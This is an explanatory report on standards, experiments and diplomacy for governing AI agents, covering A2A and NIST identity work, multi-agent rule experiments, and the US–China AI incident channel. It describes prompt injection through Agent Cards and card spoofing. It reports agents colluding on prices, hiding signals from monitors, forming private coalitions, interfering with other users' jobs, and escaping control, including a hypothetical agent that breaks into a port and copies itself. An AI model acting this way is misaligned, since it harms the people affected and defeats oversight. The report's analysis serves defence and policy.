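In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, started the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three aims as industry-led standards with American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page presents it partly as a way to secure American dominance in AI. That may make China less likely to adopt a resulting standard, and any standard meant to prevent conflict between rival states would need China's cooperation.

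The identity work is the most relevant to conflict. In the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), asked companies how AI agents differ from other software and which existing standards could apply to them. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would look for ways to trace an action to the agent that took it and then to the human authority that gave the agent permission, and would adapt existing login standards.

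The work has continued in a series of blog posts on agent identity. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) followed on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Concept papers and design principles are still some way from a standard that a company could require of its partners. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

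The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have also published voluntary advice on incidents involving highly capable agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. This excludes an agent that sabotages a competitor on its owner's orders. The definition makes sense for advice about losing control of AI, but a standard for preventing conflict would also have to cover agents that follow orders.

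### The case for setting standards early

Early choices in a protocol tend to last. Version 1.0 of A2A changed the message format, so software written for version 0.3 could not read the new messages. Developers have responded by running both versions side by side, and the specification requires agents to treat any request without a version number as version 0.3. The JavaScript toolkit for version 1.0 came out four months after the specification. MuleSoft, which sells software for linking business systems, made the switch in August, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026). The protocol's supporters wanted these changes. A later change that imposed new duties on them would probably spread more slowly.

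Features can stay optional for a long time. Version 0.3, released in July 2025, added signatures to Agent Cards, and they are still optional. Anyone who wants agents to identify their principals, or to wait before a commitment becomes binding, has reason to propose these rules before millions of agents depend on their absence.

Compatibility also gives rivals a reason to cooperate. If everyone else's agents use A2A, a company gains little from an incompatible protocol, just as a driver gains nothing from choosing the other side of the road. Companies therefore have reason to follow such a standard largely without enforcement, which helps explain why competitors agreed on A2A so quickly. It went from release to a stable version with more than 150 supporters within about a year, while price bands for American shares took almost three years after the Flash Crash. A year is short enough for a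 slow takeoff and might be short enough for a moderately fast one.

The same argument doesn't apply to every rule that would reduce conflict. Suppose a standard requires agents to wait an hour before a commitment becomes binding. A company whose agent skips the wait can commit first and may get a better deal, so it has a reason to break the rule even when everyone else follows it. Such rules need somebody to enforce them. Companies adopted a message format quickly, but that is weak evidence that they would adopt restraints as quickly.

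### Objections

A2A was written for commerce and largely ignores conflict. It treats every interaction as one agent doing a job for another, which poorly describes two agents with competing claims to the same thing. Extensions could address this, and anyone can write one. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* says that an agent can mark an extension as required, and a client must then comply with it. A large marketplace could therefore require agents to state offers in a common format, or accept a named arbitrator, before they trade there. This would provide some of the enforcement that the protocol lacks, at least where one operator controls access to something agents need.

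Making systems easier to connect can also spread failures. *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension*, by the security company Mindgard, describes a requirement that appeared in earlier documents for an MCP extension but not in the published version. A server can therefore comply without checking who is asking about a task, which lets anyone with the task's identifier read the results, insert responses or cancel the work. Every developer who follows the published text may reproduce this weakness. A2A requires such checks but has other weaknesses. Ghumare describes attacks in which someone hides instructions in an Agent Card, and those instructions enter the prompt of any agent that reads the card. An agent that obeys them could spread the problem to the agents it hires.

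A common protocol would also give agents a convenient channel for fixing prices, but the added risk is probably smaller than it sounds, because agents can already reach each other by email or through ordinary websites. A2A also gives each exchange an identifier that investigators could look for. Whether agents collude when they have the chance depends more on how they are inclined to behave than on the channel.

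The objection that hostile parties need not comply is harder to answer. Some can pretend to comply. For example, an attacker can copy a trusted company's Agent Card and change only the address to which clients send their work. A client can detect this by checking the card's signature, if it already knows which key to trust. Honest agents can also refuse to deal with agents that lack credentials, so that an agent has to identify itself to trade with them. Chan and colleagues compare this to browsers warning users about insecure websites.

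*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) suggests a way to trace agents whose owners haven't registered them. An investigator places a distinctive phrase or idea in material the agent will read, and the agent's model supplier searches its records for it. In the paper's tests, distinctive phrases worked almost perfectly when owners weren't trying to hide. When owners were trying to hide, distinctive ideas could still be detected after rewording, and filtering them out made the agent worse at its task. The supplier's records could also help investigators after an incident. But the method needs the supplier's cooperation, so it can't identify somebody who runs a downloaded model on their own computers.

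Refusing to trade also can't deter an agent that isn't trying to trade. A state's cyber agent doesn't read a power grid's Agent Card or open a task before attacking it. Shared standards can reduce conflict among parties that want something from each other, which probably includes most companies most of the time. They can do much less between hostile states, whose governments would need another way to find out what the other side's systems are doing.

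## Experiments that give groups of AI agents rules

A company that runs many AI agents, or a marketplace where other people's agents meet, can standardize their messages, and it can also put one agent in charge, make agents read their messages before they act, or fine those that break an agreement. Researchers can test such rules far more cheaply than a treaty by giving language-model agents the same task under different rules and comparing the results.

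### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Suppose four researchers share an overnight budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that language models process. Their jobs need 288 million, so they can't all run in full. Each researcher's AI agent has information about how important its own user's jobs are.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen ran 77 scenarios of this kind in *Worse Together* (2026). The users competed for computing budgets, appointments at a full clinic, testing time before a software release, and influence over group orders and bookings. In each scenario, either a single coordinator served every user or each user had a separate agent, with or without a way to message the other agents. The tests covered up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, usually with 20 runs per scenario and arrangement.

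With computing budgets, a Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result on average. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% with messaging and 7% without it. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 scored 32%, 12% and 2% in the same three setups. The gap between coordinators and teams with messaging was smaller in the software release, where coordinators reached 92–93% and the teams reached 78–81%.

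Many of these failures came from inaction. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% of the agents did something during the run, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. Other failures were closer to conflict. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a rule that only protected each user's jobs might lower the total.

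In the group orders, one user made a special request, such as paying more than an even share so that the others could pay less. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of runs it ordered before the message reached it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in a rerun without it, and Sonnet 5 teams did so in 62%, compared with 30%. Letting only one lead agent place the order made almost no difference.

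A lead helped more with computing budgets, where teams that had a lead did better at every size. But in the hardest software release, adding a lead without further guidance cut the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. Telling the agents which fixes mattered most worked well even without a lead. At the clinic, clearer instructions on booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator didn't receive those instructions, so a coordinator that had them might still have done better.

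The right rule seems to depend on why a group is failing. A shared coordinator is also unlikely to work for rivals. The users in these scenarios had room to compromise, but a company would rarely let a competitor's agent decide which of its jobs to drop.

### Who is responsible for safety

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect among AI agents with the same owner and goal.

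In one task, the agents built a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend an average of at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Sepsis affected 28 of the patients, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. That would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if it discharged everyone else, so the agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending.

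Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models and about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. In a sepsis-detection task with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

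Many natural remedies didn't reliably close the gap between teams and a single agent. These included group chats, having agents review each other's work (even with instructions to look for safety problems), and telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the whole system. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to write a safety specification for everyone. This brought teams back to roughly the single agent's level in the sepsis task. In the news task, it did so for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

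Records of the sepsis runs help explain why. Each programmer worked on one part, and teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and fix it. This difference in behaviour statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Adding a safety lead made teams more likely to take these steps. The written specification hardly changed how often they did, and seems instead to have made each agent more cautious. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

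The safety score in the sepsis task counts only missed cases, so a program that treated everyone would score perfectly, and a higher score partly reflects a willingness to spend more. The study also covers only Claude models, and the AI system that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome. Still, the failure of shared responsibility is a useful warning for groups of agents with different owners, where nobody may have the authority to name a safety lead, much less allow it to change everyone's work.

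### Fines and a written constitution

AI agents are less likely to follow rules when they benefit from breaking them. The clearest test uses a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output sets the price.

Suppose two firms can both make products A and B, and the price of each product is 100 minus half the total number of units the firms make of it. Firm 1 makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and Firm 2 has the opposite costs. If each firm maximizes its own profit given the other's output, it makes about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of the other. Both prices are 63.33, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other. Prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800, while customers pay more for fewer goods.

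Either firm could cheat by also making 20 units of its rival's product, which would earn it 200 more that round and cost the rival 600. But the rival can retaliate in later rounds, so the division can last without any explicit agreement.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of two such firms. They paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with each other, and ran 90 markets under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules beyond those of the market. In the second, the models' prompts contained a "constitution" that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that their decisions might be monitored.

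The third condition used a *governance graph*, a public file that lists a firm's possible standings, the evidence that moves it from one to another, and the penalties. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, checked the market for four signs:

- both firms changing their output in the same direction at once
- their outputs staying unusually similar for several rounds
- one firm dominating a product
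- a firm concentrating on one product.

A firm's first violation brought a warning. Further violations brought fines of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of a round's profits, and a firm that persisted could be out of the market for several rounds. Firms could work their way back to good standing by competing again. Before each round, each firm saw its own standing and its rival's.

| Result | No extra rules | Constitution | Governance graph |
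|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Markets with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The constitution had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. The governance graph reduced collusion in all six pairings.

The size of the fines helps explain this. In the numerical example, a firm that divides the market and pays a 35% fine keeps 1,170 of its 1,800, less than the 1,444 it could earn by competing. If the program caught it only half the time, the average fine would be 315 per round, and dividing the market would earn slightly more than competing. To deter a firm that cares only about profit, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must at least equal the gain from colluding.

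The threat of fines didn't keep most firms honest from the start. The program took action in 81 of the 90 markets, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions.

The result has two weaknesses. The collusion score is based on concentration and specialization, which the program also penalized, so firms could have learned to make both products while still keeping total output low. Profits fell by 16%, but fines may account for part of that. The notices also gave firms specific advice in response to their behaviour, such as to diversify, which the constitution did not. None of the three conditions gave firms the notices without the fines, so the experiment can't separate the effects of enforcement and better feedback.

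Leaving punishment to the agents may not work as well. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to punish others who contributed too little to a common fund. This option raised final contributions by about twelve tokens in the human study that the experiment copied, but contributions fell slightly among the AI agents.

### Contracts, reputation and delay

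Agents can also agree on their own penalties. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the games that models played rather than how the models were trained. It tested six models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, in four games where each player does better by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. It ran every combination of models three times.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the players sign a contract under which a lone defector must give the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns only 1 point, while cooperating earns 2, so even a selfish player should cooperate. In the experiment, agents proposed contracts, voted on them and could then accept or reject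 the winning contract.

With no such arrangement, the agents achieved only 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Contracts raised this to 80%, letting agents hand their decision to a mediator with a publicly known plan raised it to 70%, and playing repeatedly with the same partner raised it to 59%. Reputation helped much less. Agents that changed partners each round but could see the new partner's past behaviour achieved 32%, and a fuller history reduced this to 23%. This matters for proposals to give agents lasting identities, because a record of past behaviour helps little if other agents don't respond to it sensibly.

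Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. Cooperation rose to nearly 100% with contracts, mediators or repeated play, but almost disappeared without any such arrangement. Competitive pressure can therefore favour cooperation if the rules reward it.

The speed of interaction also affects cooperation, though the evidence is thinner. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had two agents, running on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, play a continuous prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. The agents could change their choice every second, but each change took effect only after a fixed delay. They ran ten trials at each delay. Cooperation was most common with no delay, fell sharply with delays of 5 or 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 or 20 seconds.

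Nishimoto and colleagues suggest that a short delay tempts agents to defect because retaliation comes late. In one trial, an agent took its opponent's slow response for patience and defected again. Longer delays slow the cycle of retaliation, which may explain the partial recovery. A compulsory waiting period could therefore make conflict worse if it is long enough to delay retaliation against a defector but too short to calm the dispute. The figures can't guide policy because a 20-second delay took up a third of the game.

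Human approval would also add a delay, but a person can refuse. None of these experiments tested human refusal, so they provide little evidence of how much human mediation reduces conflict.

### Collusion as the cost of better cooperation

Two firms that divide a market are cooperating at their customers' expense. The contracts that worked well in the prisoner's dilemma could make such a division more stable. In the Cournot example, a firm gains 200 by entering its rival's market. If both firms had signed a contract with a penalty of 300 for doing so, the firm would lose 100 instead. Courts refuse to enforce such contracts between companies, but an automatic contract system would have to identify them before it could refuse.

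Letting agents communicate brings a similar risk. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that AI sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to each other. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes earlier workplace experiments in which some agents used a private channel to form coalitions and gain at their own team's expense. Agents that check each other's work for a human supervisor might also agree to hide mistakes.

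Banning open messages wouldn't be enough to prevent collusion, since firms can divide a market just by watching each other's output. Agents could also hide signals in their choice of words or the timing of their bids. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns against training agents to avoid a monitor that looks for open collusion, because this rewards them for colluding in less visible ways.

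Adding competitors can reduce collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three patient agents raised prices 36% above the competitive level, while five raised them only 3%. But larger groups also coordinate less well when coordination is desirable, as the inactive teams of sixteen showed, so a designer can't choose a group size just by maximizing or minimizing cooperation.

None of these experiments shows that a rule reduced conflict without raising collusion, because none measured both. Paliskara and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test for collusion, and the games in *CoopEval* had no outsiders whom the players could exploit. The governance graph reduced collusion, but the firms in that experiment had no dispute to settle. The check that makes agents read their messages is probably one of the safer options, because it opens no new channel between them.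 A safety lead may also be fairly safe if its duties extend to people outside the group. Contracts seem riskier, since they work equally well for any bargain the parties want to keep.

### Enforcement outside the laboratory

The experimenters guaranteed that their rules would hold. A firm in the Cournot market couldn't hide its output, refuse to pay a fine or move to a market without fines. In *CoopEval*, the software made the payments the contracts required. A marketplace operator could come close to this guarantee by holding deposits and controlling access, but hostile states have no such operator.

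The stakes were also fictional, as they are in experiments that use language models as negotiators or war-game players. An owner with billions at stake would have much more reason to look for loopholes, and more time to do it than these short runs allowed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to stay just within the governance graph's fixed thresholds.

Even so, some of these rules could work at machine speed, as trading halts do. The governance graph imposes fines without waiting for a person, and a platform could add a message check through a software update. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

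## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

Hostile states can agree to warn each other, even though they can't rely on a marketplace operator to restrain their agents. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

If a government's AI agent goes astray and damages something abroad, the government could use the channel to quickly explain that it did not order an attack, though the victim might not believe it.

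### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. The talks lapsed when the US administration changed in January 2025. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but didn't formalize it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

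After meeting Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not say how it would work. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) adds that the plan included an emergency hotline, and that Bessent counted runaway agents among the main risks. Two months earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face.

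Trump and Xi endorsed the channel at their Washington summit on 24–25 September. On 10 November Bessent said its purpose was for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the dialogue in Shenzhen to cover ways to test advanced models before release, and said it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

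The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced no announced progress on the channel. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), doesn't mention the channel. Neither does the Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). It reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. Neither account shows whether the dialogue session planned for November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

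### Two short texts

The American and Chinese texts from the September summit match on nearly every point, partly because they contain so little. The White House announced that the two countries had "established" a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed on a channel for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the announcement didn't explain what would count as an incident.

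Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the agreement, quotes all three sentences on AI in the Chinese text. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next session in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese text doesn't define an incident either.

The most visible difference is the name of the technology. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said both leaders had agreed to it, but the Chinese text kept the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. The difference could matter if someone later argued that the agreement covers only very advanced systems.

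The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". When a journalist asked whether the channel reflected the American approach more than China's, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). A narrow channel is compatible with both positions, which may be why the two sides agreed on it within a week.

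### What the governments have left open

Governments can use a channel to ask each other questions and to give warnings. Although they can ask questions without defining an incident, an obligation to warn requires a definition. Otherwise, either side could stay silent and later claim that it had followed the rules.

American press reports, as Huxiu summarizes them, suggest a high threshold, limited to incidents that could seriously threaten national security, such as sabotage by a runaway AI system or an attack on critical infrastructure. Huxiu cites a British research centre's count of 306 cases in July 2026 of AI systems escaping human control in some way, about ten a day, most of them without serious harm. Some threshold is necessary, because officials would soon stop reading the messages if every case led to one.

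Neither text settles who decides whether an incident meets the threshold. If each government judges its own incidents, it can keep quiet about embarrassing ones. Joint judgment would be fairer, but a government would have to disclose an incident to find out whether disclosure was required. One way around this is to list triggers that the victim can also observe, such as an agent entering the control system of a foreign port or power station.

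It's also unclear who would answer the hotline. Bessent, who leads on the American side, runs the Treasury, which doesn't command cyber forces or oversee AI laboratories. According to Huxiu, China's foreign ministry referred a question about the hotline to the responsible department, while the commerce ministry confirmed only that a first formal dialogue had taken place. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the hotline was still a concept. Huxiu concludes that China accepted the dialogue but not the hotline, which is probably too strong, since the Chinese text includes an agreement to establish the channel.

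The two governments also have not settled how quickly to report incidents or how to enforce reporting. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November talks decide which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report. It also reported that Chinese negotiators had left specific issues for November because time was short in September.

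Neither government has explained what should follow a warning. They could agree that the recipient should hold back from retaliating, or that the sender should shut the system down and share its records. Without such a rule, a warning informs the recipient but doesn't commit either of them to anything.

### The Chinese cargo ship

On 18 September, two days before the New York talks, CNN reported that the American military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report written with the help of AI. This happened in the Middle East in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) summarizes CNN's account, which relied on four anonymous sources. American intelligence indicated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons, and American forces prepared to intercept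 it.

According to *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, the more detailed summary by the newsletter writer Brittiney V (2026), an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to format this finding as a standard intelligence report. Officers who received the report would have had little reason to suspect that its central claim came from a chatbot.

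Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials found on closer reading that AI had written at least part of the report, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Huxiu credits a senior analyst with rejecting the report at the last moment. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it wasn't aware of the incident.

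Huxiu attributes the channel to the near miss, mainly because CNN's report, the New York talks and the agreement came within nine days of each other, but it acknowledges that neither government has linked the channel to the incident. The timing is weak evidence because Trump and Xi had already discussed an AI dialogue in May. American officials may have had the ship in mind, but nobody has confirmed this.

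The new channel might not have helped with the ship anyway. The American officers believed they were dealing with a smuggler, so they had no reason to use a line for AI incidents. If they had asked Beijing about the cargo, they would have warned the supposed smugglers, and they would probably have dismissed a denial. A general line between the two militaries would fit the case better. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China's foreign ministry said after the September summit that the two sides would sign a memorandum on military crisis communications.

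### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI up to that point.

Neither government planned to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so the promise not to was easy to make. It may still be useful, because a general who proposes automating the decision would now have to ask the president to break a public commitment. But the two countries did not agree on a way to check each other's compliance, and inspectors would need access to some of each country's most secret systems.

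The agreement that Bessent described after Shenzhen is broader than the 2024 nuclear statement because it covers all "major military actions", but it is also less firm. Both governments reported the 2024 statement, whereas in the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi said only that AI should remain under human control, without mentioning military decisions.

The cargo ship incident shows that human involvement may guarantee little. An analyst passed on the report, commanders acted on it, and soldiers prepared to board, so the order to board would have complied fully with a rule that humans must make major military decisions. Somebody prevented the boarding by checking where the claim came from. A more useful promise might therefore require militaries to label AI-written intelligence and have a person trace it back to the original evidence before anyone uses force. Each military could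 adopt such a rule by itself, without trusting the other.

### Lessons from the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. They signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963, and the line opened ten weeks later. It was a teleprinter link, not a telephone, so each side had a written text to translate and consider. The memorandum specified the cable route, a backup radio link and the machines. Each government agreed to keep the line working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, and operators tested it every hour. By comparison, eight weeks after the Washington summit, the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting didn't name the offices that would run the AI channel.

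The hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. The message was believable partly because they could watch where the aircraft went.

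The United States and the Soviet Union added an obligation to warn in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. This agreement is probably the closest precedent for the AI channel. It specifies what to report and what to do next, which are two of the questions still open for AI incidents. But a possible nuclear explosion is much easier to define than a serious AI incident.

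The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 instead set rules for how American and Soviet captains should behave near each other's ships. The two navies had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions, and refrain from pointing guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became less common, and the meetings continued through the tense years of the early 1980s.

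Comparable rules for AI could forbid each side from testing agents on the other's ports, hospitals or power grids, and an annual meeting could review suspected violations. The two sides would then need a hotline less often. Enforcement would be harder than at sea, because an agent probing a port may leave only an ambiguous trail, whereas a captain can photograph a ship that comes too close. Captains also had a personal reason to follow the rules, since a collision could kill their own crews, a danger that someone running a cyber agent from an office doesn't face.

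American officials have struggled to reach their Chinese counterparts in past crises. Lim and Kok recall that they couldn't do so in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In April 2001, American calls went unanswered for hours after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

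Better equipment wouldn't have solved these problems. Chinese officials may have been unwilling to speak before their leaders had agreed on a position. Beijing also uses contact as a bargaining tool. It suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and agreed to restore military contacts only in November 2023. A channel that either side can suspend in anger is most likely to be unavailable in a crisis. The 1963 hotline was less vulnerable to this because Washington and Moscow both saw it as protection against nuclear war.

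### A hypothetical incident at a port

Suppose an American software company is testing an agent that books freight on a Saturday in July, when China is twelve hours ahead of Washington.

At 2:00 p.m. in China, the agent uses an unknown software flaw to enter the system that runs a large Chinese port, trying to move its bookings up the queue. By 2:10 it has rewritten thousands of container records, and the cranes have stopped. The channel can't prevent any of this, because nobody yet knows there is anything to report. Only an automatic halt in the port's own software could be fast enough.

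By 3:00 in the afternoon, the port's engineers have cut its outside connections and traced the intrusion to an agent running on servers in Virginia. They can't tell from the trace who was behind it. It could have been American intelligence, criminals who rented the servers, or a careless company. A Chinese official calls Washington, where it is 3:00 in the morning.

An unstaffed hotline can be worse than none, because the caller may take silence as evidence of an attack. Suppose Chinese officials call about an AI incident that they think has a 30% chance of being a deliberate attack. Nobody answers, because the only American official with authority to speak is asleep. The Chinese officials believe that the call would go unanswered in 30% of attacks but only 10% of accidents. Out of 100 such incidents, 30 would be attacks, with 9 unanswered calls, and 70 would be accidents, with 7 unanswered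 calls. The silence therefore raises their estimate of the chance of an attack to 9 in 16, or 56%. Without a hotline, it would have stayed at 30%.

Now suppose a duty officer answers at once. The officer sends the server addresses to the cloud provider, which identifies the company by 4:00, and by 5:00 the company has shut the agent down. This may be the channel's most valuable contribution, and it requires an officer who can reach private firms in the middle of the night. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, says the plan lacks private-sector involvement.

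At 5:30 Washington sends a message that it ordered no attack. A government that had ordered one would send the same message, so the denial alone should leave Chinese officials' estimate that this was an attack at 30%. Washington would be more convincing if it also handed over the agent's records and details of the flaw. An attacker would want to keep the flaw for later use, so disclosing it is a sacrifice, like the signals Fearon considers believable. If Chinese officials expect such a disclosure after 80% of accidents but only 20% of attacks, their estimate falls from 30% to about 10%.

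At 8:00 a second port fails. The company had missed that the agent copied itself to another server, and the earlier assurance now looks like a lie. The first message would be more credible now if it had stated what the company had and hadn't checked.

The timetable also holds only if people on both sides are still making the decisions. If China had authorized its cyber agents to retaliate automatically, they could have struck at 2:11, nearly an hour before anyone picked up a telephone. So even in a slow takeoff, a channel is useful mainly after the first few minutes, to keep people from making things worse.

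### The value of talking and the risk of false comfort

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University quoted by Lim and Kok, argues that the channel requires only that both sides recognize shared vulnerabilities, not that they trust each other. Agreed contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Regular use should also make later emergencies easier to handle, because officials learn whom to call and how much the other side usually reveals. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, support building such contact in advance. The two sides could start with monthly drills using invented incidents, which would take few resources and quickly show whether officials respond.

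This habit may be fragile because the dialogue, according to Huxiu, is part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. The consultations give it a fixed schedule, but the next tariff dispute could halt it. A dialogue can also end easily when one government changes, as happened with the Geneva talks of 2024.

A channel could also help a government deceive its rival. Before the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet intelligence officer who carried private messages between the leaders assured the Kennedy administration that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive. AI provides an especially convenient excuse, because a government can carry out an attack and then report that an agent escaped from a test. This story becomes more plausible as genuine escapes become more common. A government could also send false warnings to learn how quickly its rival reacts and what it can detect.

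False comfort may be a more common problem than deception. Leaders who believe they can always call each other might accept more dangerous deployments, such as cyber agents authorized to strike back. The announcement may also reduce pressure for more effective measures. Harjani expects little change in the competition, since companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage.

Events so far support Harjani. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. But a channel can reduce the risk of accidental conflict without ending the race, as the 1963 hotline did while both superpowers kept building missiles. It becomes harmful mainly if governments treat it as a substitute for restraint.

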